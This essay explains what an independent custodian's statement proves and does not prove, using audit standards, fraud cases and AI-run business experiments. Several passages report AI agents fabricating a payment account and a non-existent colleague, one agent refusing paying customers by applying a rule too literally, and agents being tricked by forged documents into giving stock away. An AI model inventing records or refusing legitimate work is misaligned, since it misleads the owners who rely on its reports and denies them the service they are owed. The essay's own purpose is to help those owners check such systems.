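# What independent custody proves about an organization, and what it cannot show

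## What is independent custody, and what does a custodian get to see?

Independent custody is an arrangement in which an outside party, the custodian, holds an organization's assets and keeps the record of them, while other people decide what to do with them. Custodians are usually banks, brokers or warehouses, and the assets may be money, securities or goods. The arrangement protects the organization's principals, the people it is supposed to serve and answer to, such as a company's owners, an association's members or a state's citizens. Principals seldom watch the daily business, so they rely on reports, which are usually written by the managers whose conduct is in question. A custodian, who does not run the business, can give them a second account of one part of it.

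Auditors have long had to judge how much they can rely on such an account. The same question now arises when AI systems run shops and small online firms with real money. The bank balance is the easiest thing for the owner of such a firm to check, and it comes from a source the AI doesn't control. But it shows only how much money the firm has in the bank.

### Deciding, holding and recording

Independent custody is one form of segregation of duties, the practice of dividing a transaction among several people. The University of Northern Iowa's guide *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* separates custody of assets, authorization of the transactions that affect them, and the recording of those transactions, so that no employee is in a position "both to perpetrate and to conceal errors or fraud". A cashier who also keeps the ledger can take $500 and write it out of the books. Without access to the ledger,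 the cashier can still take the money, but the books will then show $500 more than the till contains, and someone will eventually ask about the difference.

The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* gives the example of a local government with four employees. Robert handles customers' cash payments but cannot change the accounting records or move funds between accounts. Michael, Angela and Beth divide the recording, transfers and reconciliation (comparing the organization's books with the bank's record and explaining every difference), and none of them has access to customers' payments.

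US federal agencies work under the same division. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* names the three duties as authority, custody and accounting. It also acknowledges that no division of labour absolutely prevents two or more employees from colluding. Handing custody to a separate firm makes collusion harder, since a dishonest manager then has to corrupt another firm's staff.

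An outside custodian probably matters more when AI systems do the internal work. A firm could assign approval, bookkeeping and reconciliation to three AI agents and draw an organization chart that looks just like the handbook's. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that an apparently single agent is often an ensemble of instances. Conversely, three agents on a chart may be instances of one model, and an error or a bad goal in one may well be present in the others. A bank acting as custodian avoids this problem as long as it does not run its own checks on the same model.

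The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s custody rule, *§ 275.206(4)–2* (2011), generally requires investment advisers with custody of clients' money or securities to keep them with a "qualified custodian". That can be a bank, a registered broker-dealer, a futures commission merchant, or a foreign financial institution that keeps clients' assets apart from its own. The rule is still in use, and the SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 Supporting Statement* (2025) calls the requirement necessary to safeguard assets that the adviser controls or can access.

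The rule defines custody broadly, which matters beyond the advisory business. An adviser has custody if it holds client assets or has the authority to obtain them, for instance through a power of attorney that lets it withdraw money on its own instruction. An adviser with that authority legally has custody even if a bank holds all the money.

The other detail concerns independence. The rule lets a company related to the adviser act as custodian, and even the adviser itself, at the price of extra inspections. The SEC presumes that a related custodian is not "operationally independent" unless it meets four conditions:

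- The adviser's creditors have no claim on the client assets.
- The adviser's staff have no access to those assets and no power to divert them for the adviser's benefit.
- The staff on the two sides who can reach the assets do not share a supervisor.
- The adviser's staff hold no position with the custodian and do not share its premises.

A "qualified" custodian may still be the manager's sister company, so anyone who reads a custodian's statement needs to find out whether the custodian is independent of the manager.

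### What passes before the custodian

A custodian learns about an organization by holding its assets and carrying out its instructions. A bank knows the balance of each account it keeps, the instructions it has received, and the payee, amount and date of each payment. Under the custody rule, clients must receive a statement at least every quarter showing the amount of money and of each security at the end of the period, and every transaction during it. An adviser that opened the account and also sends its own statements must urge clients to compare them with the custodian's.

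Suppose a manager orders a bank to pay $40,000 to Northgate Supplies on 3 March. The bank sees which account the money leaves, whose credentials were used for the order, Northgate's name and account number, the amount, the date, and whatever the manager typed in the reference line. It does not see the contract, and it usually cannot tell whether Northgate delivered anything or whether the manager's brother owns the company. The bank is responsible for establishing that the order came from someone with authority to give it, while the organization is responsible for judging whether the payment is a good idea.

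Records of incoming money can be less detailed. A shop that takes cards through a payment processor often receives one transfer for many sales, so its bank may never see who the individual customers are or what the shop promised them. Many things never reach the custodian, such as cash still in the till, stock on the shelves, an account at a different bank, or a loan agreement in a drawer.

### Existence, rights, completeness and valuation

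When managers present a set of accounts, they make several claims at once. Auditors call these claims assertions and use them to identify what a piece of evidence bears on. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, sorts assertions into five categories. Four matter most for custody, and a single line in a firm's books, "200 gold bars in a vault", shows how they differ.

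Existence is the claim that a reported asset is real on a stated date: on 31 December the 200 bars were in the vault. Rights is the claim that the firm owns or controls the bars, subject only to the limits it has disclosed, and is not minding them for a customer. Valuation is the claim that the books carry the bars at an appropriate amount. For dollars in a bank this hardly arises, while for shares in a private company it can be most of the difficulty. Completeness is the claim that the accounts leave out nothing that belongs in them, above all no debt. If the firm borrowed to buy the gold and never recorded the loan, every statement it makes about the bars may be true and the accounts will still be badly wrong. (The remaining category, presentation and disclosure, concerns how the accounts classify and describe things.)

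The PCAOB also separates the reliability of evidence from its relevance, and requires both. A custodian's evidence does well on reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than the company's own, and evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else. This is why auditors use confirmations, which are replies that an outside party sends straight to them. Relevance depends on the assertion under test and on whether the test looks for overstatement or understatement. If an honest vault keeper counts 200 bars, the count is strong evidence that the bars exist, but even repeated counts would provide no evidence about the missing loan.

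### AI-run organizations and drift

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including those about money. The ones that exist in 2026 are small, and many are experiments. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that an agent named Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The startup Skyfall AI intends to acquire a business and put an AI in charge of it, with the goal of doubling its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

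Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three AI models each founded and ran five online businesses, gives the clearest view of the money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, and the ability to start sub-agents. After 77 hours, the fifteen businesses had together made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, and none was profitable. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test a few months earlier in which seven models, each with $300 and a computer, earned nothing in 72 hours.

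The separation of duties in Andon Labs' test was only partial. A bank held the money and kept its own record, but the agent had a debit card. The SEC's broad definition of custody applies to investment advisers, not to anyone in this test, but under it the agent would have custody because it could withdraw the money at any time. The principals' main protection was the bank's record, which the agent could not edit. Financial firms are now building services for AI agents. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* lists payment services for agents from Stripe and Mastercard, and a forthcoming one from Visa.

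The two tests also show why completeness needs a separate check, since an AI-run firm's largest cost may never pass through its own account. The $2,742 excludes the cost of the computing that ran the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In the Bottleneck Labs test, computing accounted for about $2,800 of the nearly $3,200 the agents spent.

Each of these firms has human principals, and for now the law requires people to fill some positions. Arbel and colleagues cite Delaware's requirement that corporate directors be natural persons. They propose a new legal form that humans would own and AIs would run. But they observe that AI agents already make "innumerable decisions that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and that an agent pursues a task as it understands it, adding its own subgoals along the way. They expect gaps between what humans want and what AIs do as long as AI alignment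 remains unsolved.

Drift is a gap of this kind in an organization. What the organization does moves further from what its principals want, whether or not anyone intends it. This need not involve theft, or even a mistake that anyone would notice at the time. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organizations give control away to AI "one delegation at a time", and that failure in these systems more often appears as fluent output that conceals drift than as a visible error.

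Among the fifteen firms, those run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable course, and it applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. An owner who wanted a working business was left with an idle one, yet the bank statements of Astra's firms would on average have looked better than those of the firms that sold something.

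### A business scored by its bank balance

Andon Labs had earlier built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation that scores an AI model only on its closing bank balance. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers and orders from them by email. Goods arrive at a storage room, and the model moves them to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine's spot costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

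The designers added problems based on their experience with real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries may arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers may write at any time to demand costly refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the results, notes that the headline score averages five runs per model and that Andon Labs puts a strong human strategy at roughly $63,000. The best average on the leaderboard, $15,514.70 for GPT-6 Astra, is about a quarter of that.

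The design is useful for thinking about custody because of its scoring rule. The model is told that its judges will look "solely" at the bank balance at the end of the year, and that unrealized profits do not count. Card payments reach the account automatically within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the model collects it. Uncollected cash and unsold stock therefore add nothing to the score, and refunds that the model owes but has not paid do not reduce it. The judge of a run is like a principal who sees only the custodian's closing balance.

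### Four firms with the same statement

In a hypothetical example, the same independent bank sends the owners of four firms accurate statements for the same date, each showing $10 million.

| Firm | Custodian's statement | What else is true of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | It owes $2 million and is sound. |
| B | $10 million | It has pledged all $10 million to guarantee another company's loan. |
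| C | $10 million | It has $14 million of debt that its books leave out, so it is worth minus $4 million. |
| D | $10 million | It gained $3 million by refusing refunds it owed, and it spent $4 million on things its owners never approved. |

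## What does a custodian's statement establish, and when can it be believed?

The owners of all four firms learned the same fact, that $10 million was in a particular account, under the firm's name, on a particular date. A custodian's statement establishes only this, and each part of it needs to be read strictly.

The statement gives the balance at one moment, usually the close of business on its date. A manager who borrows $6 million on 30 December and repays it on 2 January will get an accurate year-end statement that includes $6 million the firm does not normally have. A list of transactions would show the money arriving and leaving, but a closing balance would not. The name on the statement shows whom the bank treats as its customer. That is usually good evidence of ownership, though the customer may be holding the money for someone else or may have pledged it to a lender.

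A custodian's knowledge of the amount depends on the asset. A bank that reports a $10 million deposit is reporting its own debt to the customer, and nobody is better placed to know the amount. A vault keeper who reports 200 gold bars has counted them but may never have tested the metal. A bank that reports the value of units in an investment fund is usually repeating a price it got from the fund.

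Within those limits, a genuine statement from an honest bank is close to the best evidence available about a company. But principals and auditors usually see a sheet of paper or a PDF, and they have to work out where it came from.

### Why the route matters

Suppose an auditor is 95% sure, before asking, that a firm's $10 million exists. If it does, a request for proof will produce a clean document 98 times in 100. How much the document adds depends on how often one would turn up if the money did not exist. When the firm's own managers supply it, the answer is "nearly always", since a manager who has invented $10 million will hardly balk at inventing a letter. Say 90%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the auditor's confidence becomes

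0.95 × 0.98 / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 95.4%.

The letter has added almost nothing. Suppose instead that the auditor gets the same letter straight from the bank, and that a false one would arrive that way only once in a thousand times. Confidence rises to about 99.99%. The numbers are made up, but the gap between the two results is real and comes entirely from how the letter reached the auditor.

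A statement starts as an entry in a record. The people who keep the record read it off, and their answer travels along some channel to the reader. Something can go wrong at each of these points, which gives four conditions for believing the result:

- The custodian is real and actually holds the account in question.
- It is independent of the organization, so that it has no reason to lie for it.
- The reader reaches it through a channel that the organization does not control.
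- It keeps a record that the organization cannot write to.

A single failure is enough to make a custodian's statement unreliable. For example, even an honest bank can't help an auditor whose letters to it go to the finance director instead.

### The confirmation procedure

Auditors try to meet these conditions through confirmation. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023) traces the American requirement to 1939 and the fraud at McKesson & Robbins. The company had reported fictitious inventories and customer debts, and its auditors missed them because they never asked the customers. The profession then required auditors to ask. The standard in force until recently dated from the early 1990s, when requests went by post, and it presumed that auditors would confirm what customers owed. Many large audit firms also recommended or required confirming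 cash, but only the new standard specifically requires it for cash held by third parties.

The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2310* (2023) applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Under it, an auditor begins by deciding what to ask and whom. The respondent has to know the answer, and the auditor has to make sure the request is correctly addressed. When choosing a respondent, the auditor also has to consider anything they have heard that bears on the respondent's objectivity, for instance that a supplier would go out of business without this one customer.

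The form of the request also matters. It may state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or it may leave the figure blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form can give better evidence, because nobody can answer it without looking the figure up, but it may get fewer replies. A "negative" request asks for a reply only if the respondent disagrees. Silence may then mean agreement, or it may mean that nobody read the request, and the PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient on their own.

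The auditor selects the items, sends the requests directly and receives the replies directly. If the bank returns its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask the bank to send it again. If no reply comes, or the bank replies only by telephone, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered. These rules are strict because, by the arithmetic above, a true letter that has passed through the company's hands is little better evidence than one the company wrote.

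The PCAOB lists three signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a reply: it comes from an address other than the one on the request; it does not identify the sender, by signature or otherwise; or it contains nothing that ties it to the auditor's question, such as a copy of the original request or the email chain. An auditor who cannot establish that a reply is reliable has to find other evidence.

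For cash, the auditor may also skip the letter and check the bank's record directly, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. This removes the easiest thing to forge, but it works only if the auditor is really on the bank's website. A screenshot supplied by the company is still evidence from the company, and viewing the account through a login on the finance director's laptop is not much more reliable.

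Many US banks, and a growing number elsewhere, will answer auditors only through an intermediary, an electronic service that carries requests and replies. The auditor then has to understand the intermediary's controls against interception and alteration, determine whether they work, and examine the intermediary's ties to the company being audited. If the company could override those controls through ownership, a contract or some other business relationship, the auditor should not use the intermediary, even if the company has never overridden them. The auditor has to write to the bank directly or, if the bank refuses to answer, use another source, such as the bank's website.

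The override rule applies well to an AI-run firm. Suppose an owner tracks the firm's cash on a dashboard that the AI agent built, which fetches the balance from the bank every morning. The bank is real and independent, and the agent cannot edit its record. But the agent can change what the dashboard displays, so the owner is like an auditor using an intermediary that the company can override. The owner could fix this in about a minute by logging in at the bank with credentials the agent has never had.

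### Parmalat's forged confirmation

Parmalat was an Italian dairy group with 36,000 employees and operations in thirty countries. According to the SEC's (2003) complaint, the group's books for 2002 listed €3.95 billion of cash and securities at Bank of America in New York, in the name of Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary. Bonlat's auditors certified its accounts relying on a confirmation that appeared to come from the bank. The confirmation was forged, and neither the account nor the assets existed. In an amended complaint, the SEC lowered its figure for the overstatement of cash and securities at the end of 2002 to at least €2.4 billion, and Parmalat agreed to a judgment settling the case.

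Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, uses the testimony of Parmalat's managers to explain why the dairy company needed an imaginary bank account. Bonlat existed to absorb losses and hide money that had left the group for the founding family's other businesses. To balance its books, managers invented transactions, including a $620 million sale of powdered milk to Cuba, and they needed an account to hold the fictitious proceeds. The finance director, Fausto Tonna, testified that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random and made the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. By December 2003 its supposed balance had grown to €3.9 billion, out of €4.2 billion in cash that the whole group reported.

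The deception ended when the auditor, Grant Thornton, wrote to the bank. According to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*, the bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the document of 6 March 2003, which the auditor had obtained during its audit, was false. Storelli describes the reply as a three-line fax. Parmalat dated it to 17 December 2003, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, and within two weeks a court had declared Parmalat's main operating company insolvent.

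Bank of America was a real bank, independent of Parmalat, and Parmalat could not alter the bank's records. But the bank did not hold the account, and nobody discovered this while everyone relied on the forged document. A single inquiry through a reliable channel then exposed a fraud that years of audited accounts had hidden.

The auditor's failure to write may have been deliberate. Parmalat executives testified that the two Grant Thornton partners in charge knew the group's true condition and helped set up the schemes. The partners denied it, and the courts had not settled the matter when Storelli wrote. If the testimony is right, a better procedure would have changed little, because confirmation depends on an auditor who wants the answer, and these partners did not. Grant Thornton sent the decisive request under pressure from Consob, the Italian securities regulator.

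Some hints had also been visible without access to any bank. When Parmalat issued a €306 million convertible bond in April 2002, investors asked why a company with €1.4 billion in cash on its books was borrowing at 6%. A reply from the bank would have answered their question.

### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large revenues from partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that supposedly processed card payments on its behalf. Wirecard said a trustee held the proceeds for it, €1.9 billion by 2020, most recently in accounts at two Philippine banks. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents listing its balances were false. The auditor, EY, refused to sign the 2019 financial statements, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

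As at Parmalat, Wirecard's invented cash accounted for invented sales. Parmalat's forgers had to imitate a bank, but Wirecard had a real trustee outside the company who was prepared to vouch for the money. Getting a signed reply from a trustee appears to satisfy the audit procedure, but the trustee holds only a claim on a bank, and it is the bank that knows the balance. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money at the time. Prosecutors in Singapore charged the head of the trustee firm there with falsifying letters about the balances.

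Auditors need to be careful even with documents from inside a bank. One of the Philippine banks suspended an assistant manager whose signature appeared on a false certificate. The auditor therefore has to get the bank's reply from the department that answers such requests, using an address the auditor found independently, and not from an employee at a branch.

The criminal trial of the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants opened in Munich in December 2022 and is still under way. In September 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*, the presiding judge said the court had found no indication that the partner business ever existed. Braun maintains that it was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge, a theory the judges called speculation. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the verdict is due on 14 January 2027,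 after more than 300 days of hearings.

The claims against EY are further from being resolved. EY had approved the accounts for 2014 to 2018, and thousands of shareholders want compensation from it, partly because it is solvent and Braun is generally thought not to be. Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) describes the October 2026 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice kept EY out of the investors' model case, a procedure that bundles many similar suits. Such a case covers only claims about false information given to the capital market, and Wirecard's management had published the accounts, along with EY's approval. The court did not decide whether EY audited properly. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that shareholders can still sue EY for breach of its audit duties, and that their lawyers welcomed the decision and want to resume the suspended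 suits.

### A record the organization writes itself

Parmalat and Wirecard could not change a bank's records, so they had to forge the documents a bank would produce from them. Bernard Madoff's own staff could issue false custodian's statements, because his New York firm both managed clients' money and acted as the broker that held their securities. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, those statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

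A client who telephoned the custodian would have reached the right firm, and its employees could have read out figures that matched the statement to the cent. Asking again, or more directly, does not help when the organization keeps the record that everyone consults. This is why the SEC's custody rule requires extra inspections by an outside accountant when an adviser or a related company holds the assets, and why calling a custodian "qualified" is not enough reason to believe its statement.

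### Claims on claims: the 1MDB fund units

A custodian's statement can meet all four conditions and still establish very little if the asset is a claim on something else. In 2012, 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment company, received about $2.3 billion of units in a Cayman Islands fund in exchange for its interest in an oil venture. A subsidiary held the units at the Singapore arm of BSI, a Swiss private bank.

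The value of such a holding is

N × (A − L) / U,

where N is the number of units the customer holds, U the number the fund has issued, A the value of the fund's assets and L its debts. The custodian knows N. The fund or its administrator supplies the rest, and the custodian's statement may well print the resulting price next to the number of units, under the bank's letterhead, so that the whole line looks like something the bank knows. If A turns out to be close to zero, the bank's count of the units remains perfectly correct.

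So BSI could confirm that the units were in the account, but not what assets backed them. The units traced back to a company with two drilling ships, and outsiders had no market price to check the $2.3 billion valuation against. KPMG, then 1MDB's auditor, asked for more evidence about the underlying assets, and 1MDB replaced the firm. In 2015 the Malaysian government told parliament that the $1.1 billion still at BSI was cash, then corrected itself and said it was units. Someone who reads only the total on a bank statement may not be able to tell the two apart.

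Finding out would have meant asking the same questions about the fund: who held its assets, whether that custodian was real and independent, and whether the auditor could reach it directly. If a fund owns units in another fund, the same questions apply to that fund. The chain has to end at something its holder knows first-hand, such as a deposit, a counted object, or a share in the issuer's own register. The top layer needs checking too. Singapore's financial regulator ordered BSI's local business to close in 2016 over serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules, and several of its former bankers went to prison.

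### Proving control with a signature

Crypto-assets seem to avoid these problems because they are recorded on a public ledger that no single holder can rewrite. The ledger lists balances by address, and anyone who knows an address's private key, a very large secret number, can move its balance. Anyone with the private key can also calculate a matching public key, but there is no practical way to calculate the private key from the public key.

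The auditor can make up a random message and ask the firm to sign it with the private key for a given address. The signature is a number calculated from the message and the private key, and the auditor can check it against the public key without learning the private one. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed after the auditor chose the message. The message has to be new, or the firm could hand over a signature it had collected months before. The auditor then reads the balance off the ledger. This test doesn't depend on a bank clerk or trustee, and a signature is far harder to forge than a letterhead.

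But the test proves control of the key, not ownership of the coins. An address, unlike a bank account, doesn't have a customer's name on it. The firm may be holding its customers' coins. It may also have asked a friend to sign and pass the result along, and the auditor would see the same number. Keys are also easy to copy, so two people may be able to move the same coins, and both could pass the test.

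A firm that holds the keys to its own crypto has no independent custodian. Outsiders maintain the blockchain record, and nobody at the firm can alter it, but the firm can still transfer the coins a minute after the auditor checks them. A signature made with those keys therefore shows roughly what a bank confirmation shows for cash, which is that the asset exists and someone acting for the firm can access it at that moment.

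### What AI does to forgery

Bank letters could be forged before AI, and Tonna's team did it with a scanner more than twenty years ago. AI reduces the skill and time a forgery takes, and the effect is already visible in small documents such as receipts. The expense-software company AppZen told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had caught the previous month, compared with none a year earlier. That figure counts only the fakes AppZen caught, and restaurant receipts are very different from bank confirmations, but it does suggest that people take up forgery when it becomes easy.

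The cost of a correspondent has probably fallen more. Wirecard's scheme needed people who would sign letters and answer questions for years without contradicting each other. Such people are expensive and may expose the scheme. An AI system can write as a trustee, the trustee's assistant and a bank clerk, and keep track of what each has said. Arbel and colleagues observe that one AI can split into many instances. Three cooperative outsiders may therefore be a single program.

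As a result, two of the PCAOB's three warning signs become less useful. A forger who has seen the auditor's request can attach a copy of it and add a convincing signature. The address is still a useful check, as long as the auditor didn't get it from the company.

A custodian's statement can be false without anyone intending to deceive. In June 2025 Anthropic described how its model Claude, while running a small office shop for the company and Andon Labs, told customers for a time to send payments to an account it had made up. Claude also reported a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. Such an agent could invent a bank balance and an email exchange confirming it, and report both in the same sincere tone. The owner would discover the error at once by checking with the bank, but asking the agent for proof might produce more fabrications.

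AI systems can also be fooled by forgeries. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes how journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested a later version of the shop, in which a second AI acted as chief executive. One journalist produced a PDF about the company's legal status and minutes of a made-up meeting at which the board suspended the chief executive's powers. The agents accepted the documents and gave the stock away. An AI agent that does a firm's reconciliation should fetch the bank's record itself, since it may be no better than Parmalat's auditors at judging whether a document is genuine.

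Banks and their customers are becoming harder to reach by ordinary mail. The SEC notice recorded in 2023 that many financial institutions had told customers not to answer unsolicited letters about their accounts, for fear of phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to extract information). An honest auditor's request looks much like a good phishing attempt, and the two will be harder to tell apart now that AI makes fluent text easy to produce. That favours secure intermediaries and direct access to the bank's own system, where the auditor does not have to judge whether a letter looks right, though whoever controls the login also controls the evidence the auditor receives.

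## Does it show that the assets are the organization's own and free of other claims?

Suppose an auditor logs in at the bank and finds the $10 million in an account under the firm's name. This shows that the money exists, but the firm may not own it or be free to spend it. A payroll company, for example, holds its clients' wages for a few days each month but never owns them. A firm that has pledged its deposit as security for a loan owns the deposit but can't spend it until it has repaid the loan. Auditors treat both problems as questions about rights. The lender's claim on the deposit is called an encumbrance, and an ordinary bank statement might not mention it.

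### Who can reach the money, and whether the bank knows

A toolmaker might keep $10 million at a bank and pledge it to a lender, giving the lender the right to take the money if the toolmaker fails to repay a loan. If the bank made the loan, it knows about the pledge from its own files. Any other lender will usually insist on a control agreement, a contract in which the toolmaker, the lender and the bank agree that the bank will follow the lender's instructions about the account without the toolmaker's consent. The bank then knows about the pledge because it signed the agreement. Under many such agreements, the toolmaker can use the account as before until the lender sends the bank a notice and the bank freezes the account, so the monthly statements look normal until then.

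A bank does not need a pledge to set off a debt against a deposit. If the toolmaker also has an overdue $8 million loan from the bank that holds its $10 million deposit, the bank may usually subtract the loan and pay out only $2 million. The bank knows both figures, but the deposit statement shows only the $10 million. The bank will also know about any compensating balance, an amount that a borrower agrees to keep on deposit as a condition of its credit.

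A guarantee is a promise to pay another party's debt if that party doesn't. By itself, it doesn't give the lender a claim on any particular asset. The toolmaker could guarantee its sister company's loan and still spend all $10 million the next day, and its bank wouldn't know about the guarantee unless it was the lender. In the earlier example of four firms with the same statement, Firm B also pledged its $10 million to back its guarantee.

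### When a bank can report a pledge

A custodian can sometimes reveal a pledge, even though Firm B's statement showed none. The PCAOB's confirmation standard lists "assets pledged as collateral" among the subjects on which confirmation can provide relevant and reliable evidence. A bank that is the lender, or that has signed a control agreement, can report the pledge to an auditor who asks.

The standard tells auditors only to consider asking the bank about credit lines, other debts, compensating balances and guarantees, depending on the risks they see. The bank may also want the company's permission to answer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind US states' law on secured lending, a bank that has signed a control agreement does not have to confirm it to anyone else unless its customer asks it to. A principal who wants to know about pledges therefore needs the managers'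 cooperation, and their refusal would be a good reason to worry.

A custodian may have no record of a pledge made elsewhere. A lender that finances a shop's stock usually has a claim on the stock and, under the same code, on the money customers pay for it. That claim still applies when the money reaches the shop's bank account, but the bank sees an ordinary deposit.

Payment processors such as Stripe offer small firms cash advances and recover them by keeping a share of each day's card sales. An AI agent running a shop could accept an advance in an afternoon, giving the processor a claim on part of the shop's future sales. The shop's bank would see one large transfer from the processor followed by smaller ones, but a good week followed by a slow month could produce the same pattern.

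### Evergrande Property Services: real deposits, pledged for other people's debts

Evergrande Property Services manages housing estates in China and is listed in Hong Kong. Its controlling shareholder was China Evergrande, a property developer that was running out of money. In December 2020, according to Evergrande Property Services' *Key Findings of the Independent Investigation* (2023), the developer proposed a way to use its subsidiary's cash without appearing to borrow it. The property manager's companies would pledge their deposits to banks, and outside companies would borrow against the pledges and pass the money on to the developer.

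Between 28 December 2020 and 2 August 2021, six of the property manager's companies made such pledges to eight banks for the benefit of 36 outside borrowers. The borrowers defaulted, and the banks took about RMB 13.4 billion, roughly $2 billion.

The deposits were real throughout. The first pledge, of a RMB 2 billion fixed-term deposit, came three days before the end of the financial year, and a bank statement for 31 December would still have accurately listed the RMB 2 billion. By 30 June 2021, when the half-year accounts closed, at least RMB 10 billion was under pledge. The custodians were also the lenders, so they knew about the pledges, and each could have answered a question about them from its own files.

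Hong Kong's audit regulator later extended an investigation to PwC's audit of the 2020 accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's audit watchdog expands probe into embattled China Evergrande's property services*. Mingtiandi reports that the regulator's questions included how the company and PwC had classified restricted deposits and measured the pledge guarantees.

In June 2021, the developer used cash borrowed from an outside company to repay RMB 2.7 billion of its debt to the property manager. The repayment would have looked like good news to anyone reading the bank's record. The property manager's companies then pledged RMB 2.7 billion so that the outside company and five others could get financing from a bank, and the proceeds went back to the outside company. This left the property manager with a deposit it could not use in place of the money it had been owed,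 and three months later the bank took the deposit.

The investigators found that the developer's staff had proposed and approved all the pledges. Directors of the property manager had approved opening the accounts and depositing the funds, but the investigators found no evidence that its staff had signed the approvals for the pledges. The developer kept most of the companies' official seals, which Chinese firms use to execute contracts. The property manager, whose money was pledged, had failed to keep proper copies of the agreements, so the banks may well have had a fuller record of the pledges than it did.

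Evergrande Property Services did not tell its shareholders until March 2022 that banks had been taking deposits since September 2021. In the company's *Inside Information*, the board said the matter had come to light in the review of the 2021 accounts, but anyone who could log in to the bank accounts could have noticed the loss six months earlier. A Guangzhou court has since ordered various parties to repay billions of RMB to the companies that lost deposits, according to TipRanks' *Evergrande Property Services Group Faces Court Judgments on Large-Scale Deposit Pledges*, though a judgment against an insolvent borrower may be worth little.

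These banks were independent of the property manager in the ordinary sense, but they had their own interest in the deposits, which secured loans the banks had made. Some of the borrowers told the investigators that the banks had approached them to arrange the deals. The investigators could not interview the banks, so that claim remains untested. An auditor asking about a pledge can still rely on such a bank, because a lender has strong reason to assert its claim. The bank has much less reason to warn the depositor's shareholders without being asked.

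### The same collateral, several lenders

An auditor can find the bank that holds a deposit and question the bank. Car loans, invoices and spare parts are harder to verify, because a borrower can pledge the same ones to several lenders.

Suppose a finance company owns $100 million of car loans. A lender advances it $80 million against them, so the loans could lose a fifth of their value before the lender lost money. The company then pledges the same loans to a second lender on the same terms, raising its total borrowing to $160 million. If the company fails and the two lenders share the loans equally, each gets $50 million for the $80 million it lent, or 62.5 cents per dollar. If the law ranks one lender ahead of the other, the higher-ranked lender recovers its full $80 million and the other gets the remaining $20 million, or 25 cents per dollar.

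If *n* lenders each lend against the same assets at an advance rate *a*, and they share equally in assets that keep their full value, each lender recovers 1/(*n* × *a*) per dollar lent, up to the full dollar. A third lender would reduce this to about 42 cents in the example. Both lenders there could have inspected the loans beforehand and found every one genuine. They would have discovered the overlap only by comparing their lists or consulting a register that covered both.

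US prosecutors allege that Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars and lent money to buyers with poor credit, pledged the same collateral to more than one lender. It filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025) that by August 2025 the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. Double pledging explains only part of the gap. Tricolor's managers also allegedly altered loan data so that near-worthless loans appeared to meet the lenders' requirements. According to the law firm Cadwalader's summary of the indictment, the scheme began in 2018 in response to a shortage of cash.

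In a secretly recorded call shortly before Tricolor collapsed, its founder, Daniel Chu, discussed how to explain the discrepancies that lenders had found. He allegedly said there would be a problem if an auditor came and said "pull this up on your screen". The remark suggests that the lenders had been relying on data Tricolor sent them, much as Parmalat's auditors relied on a document from Parmalat.

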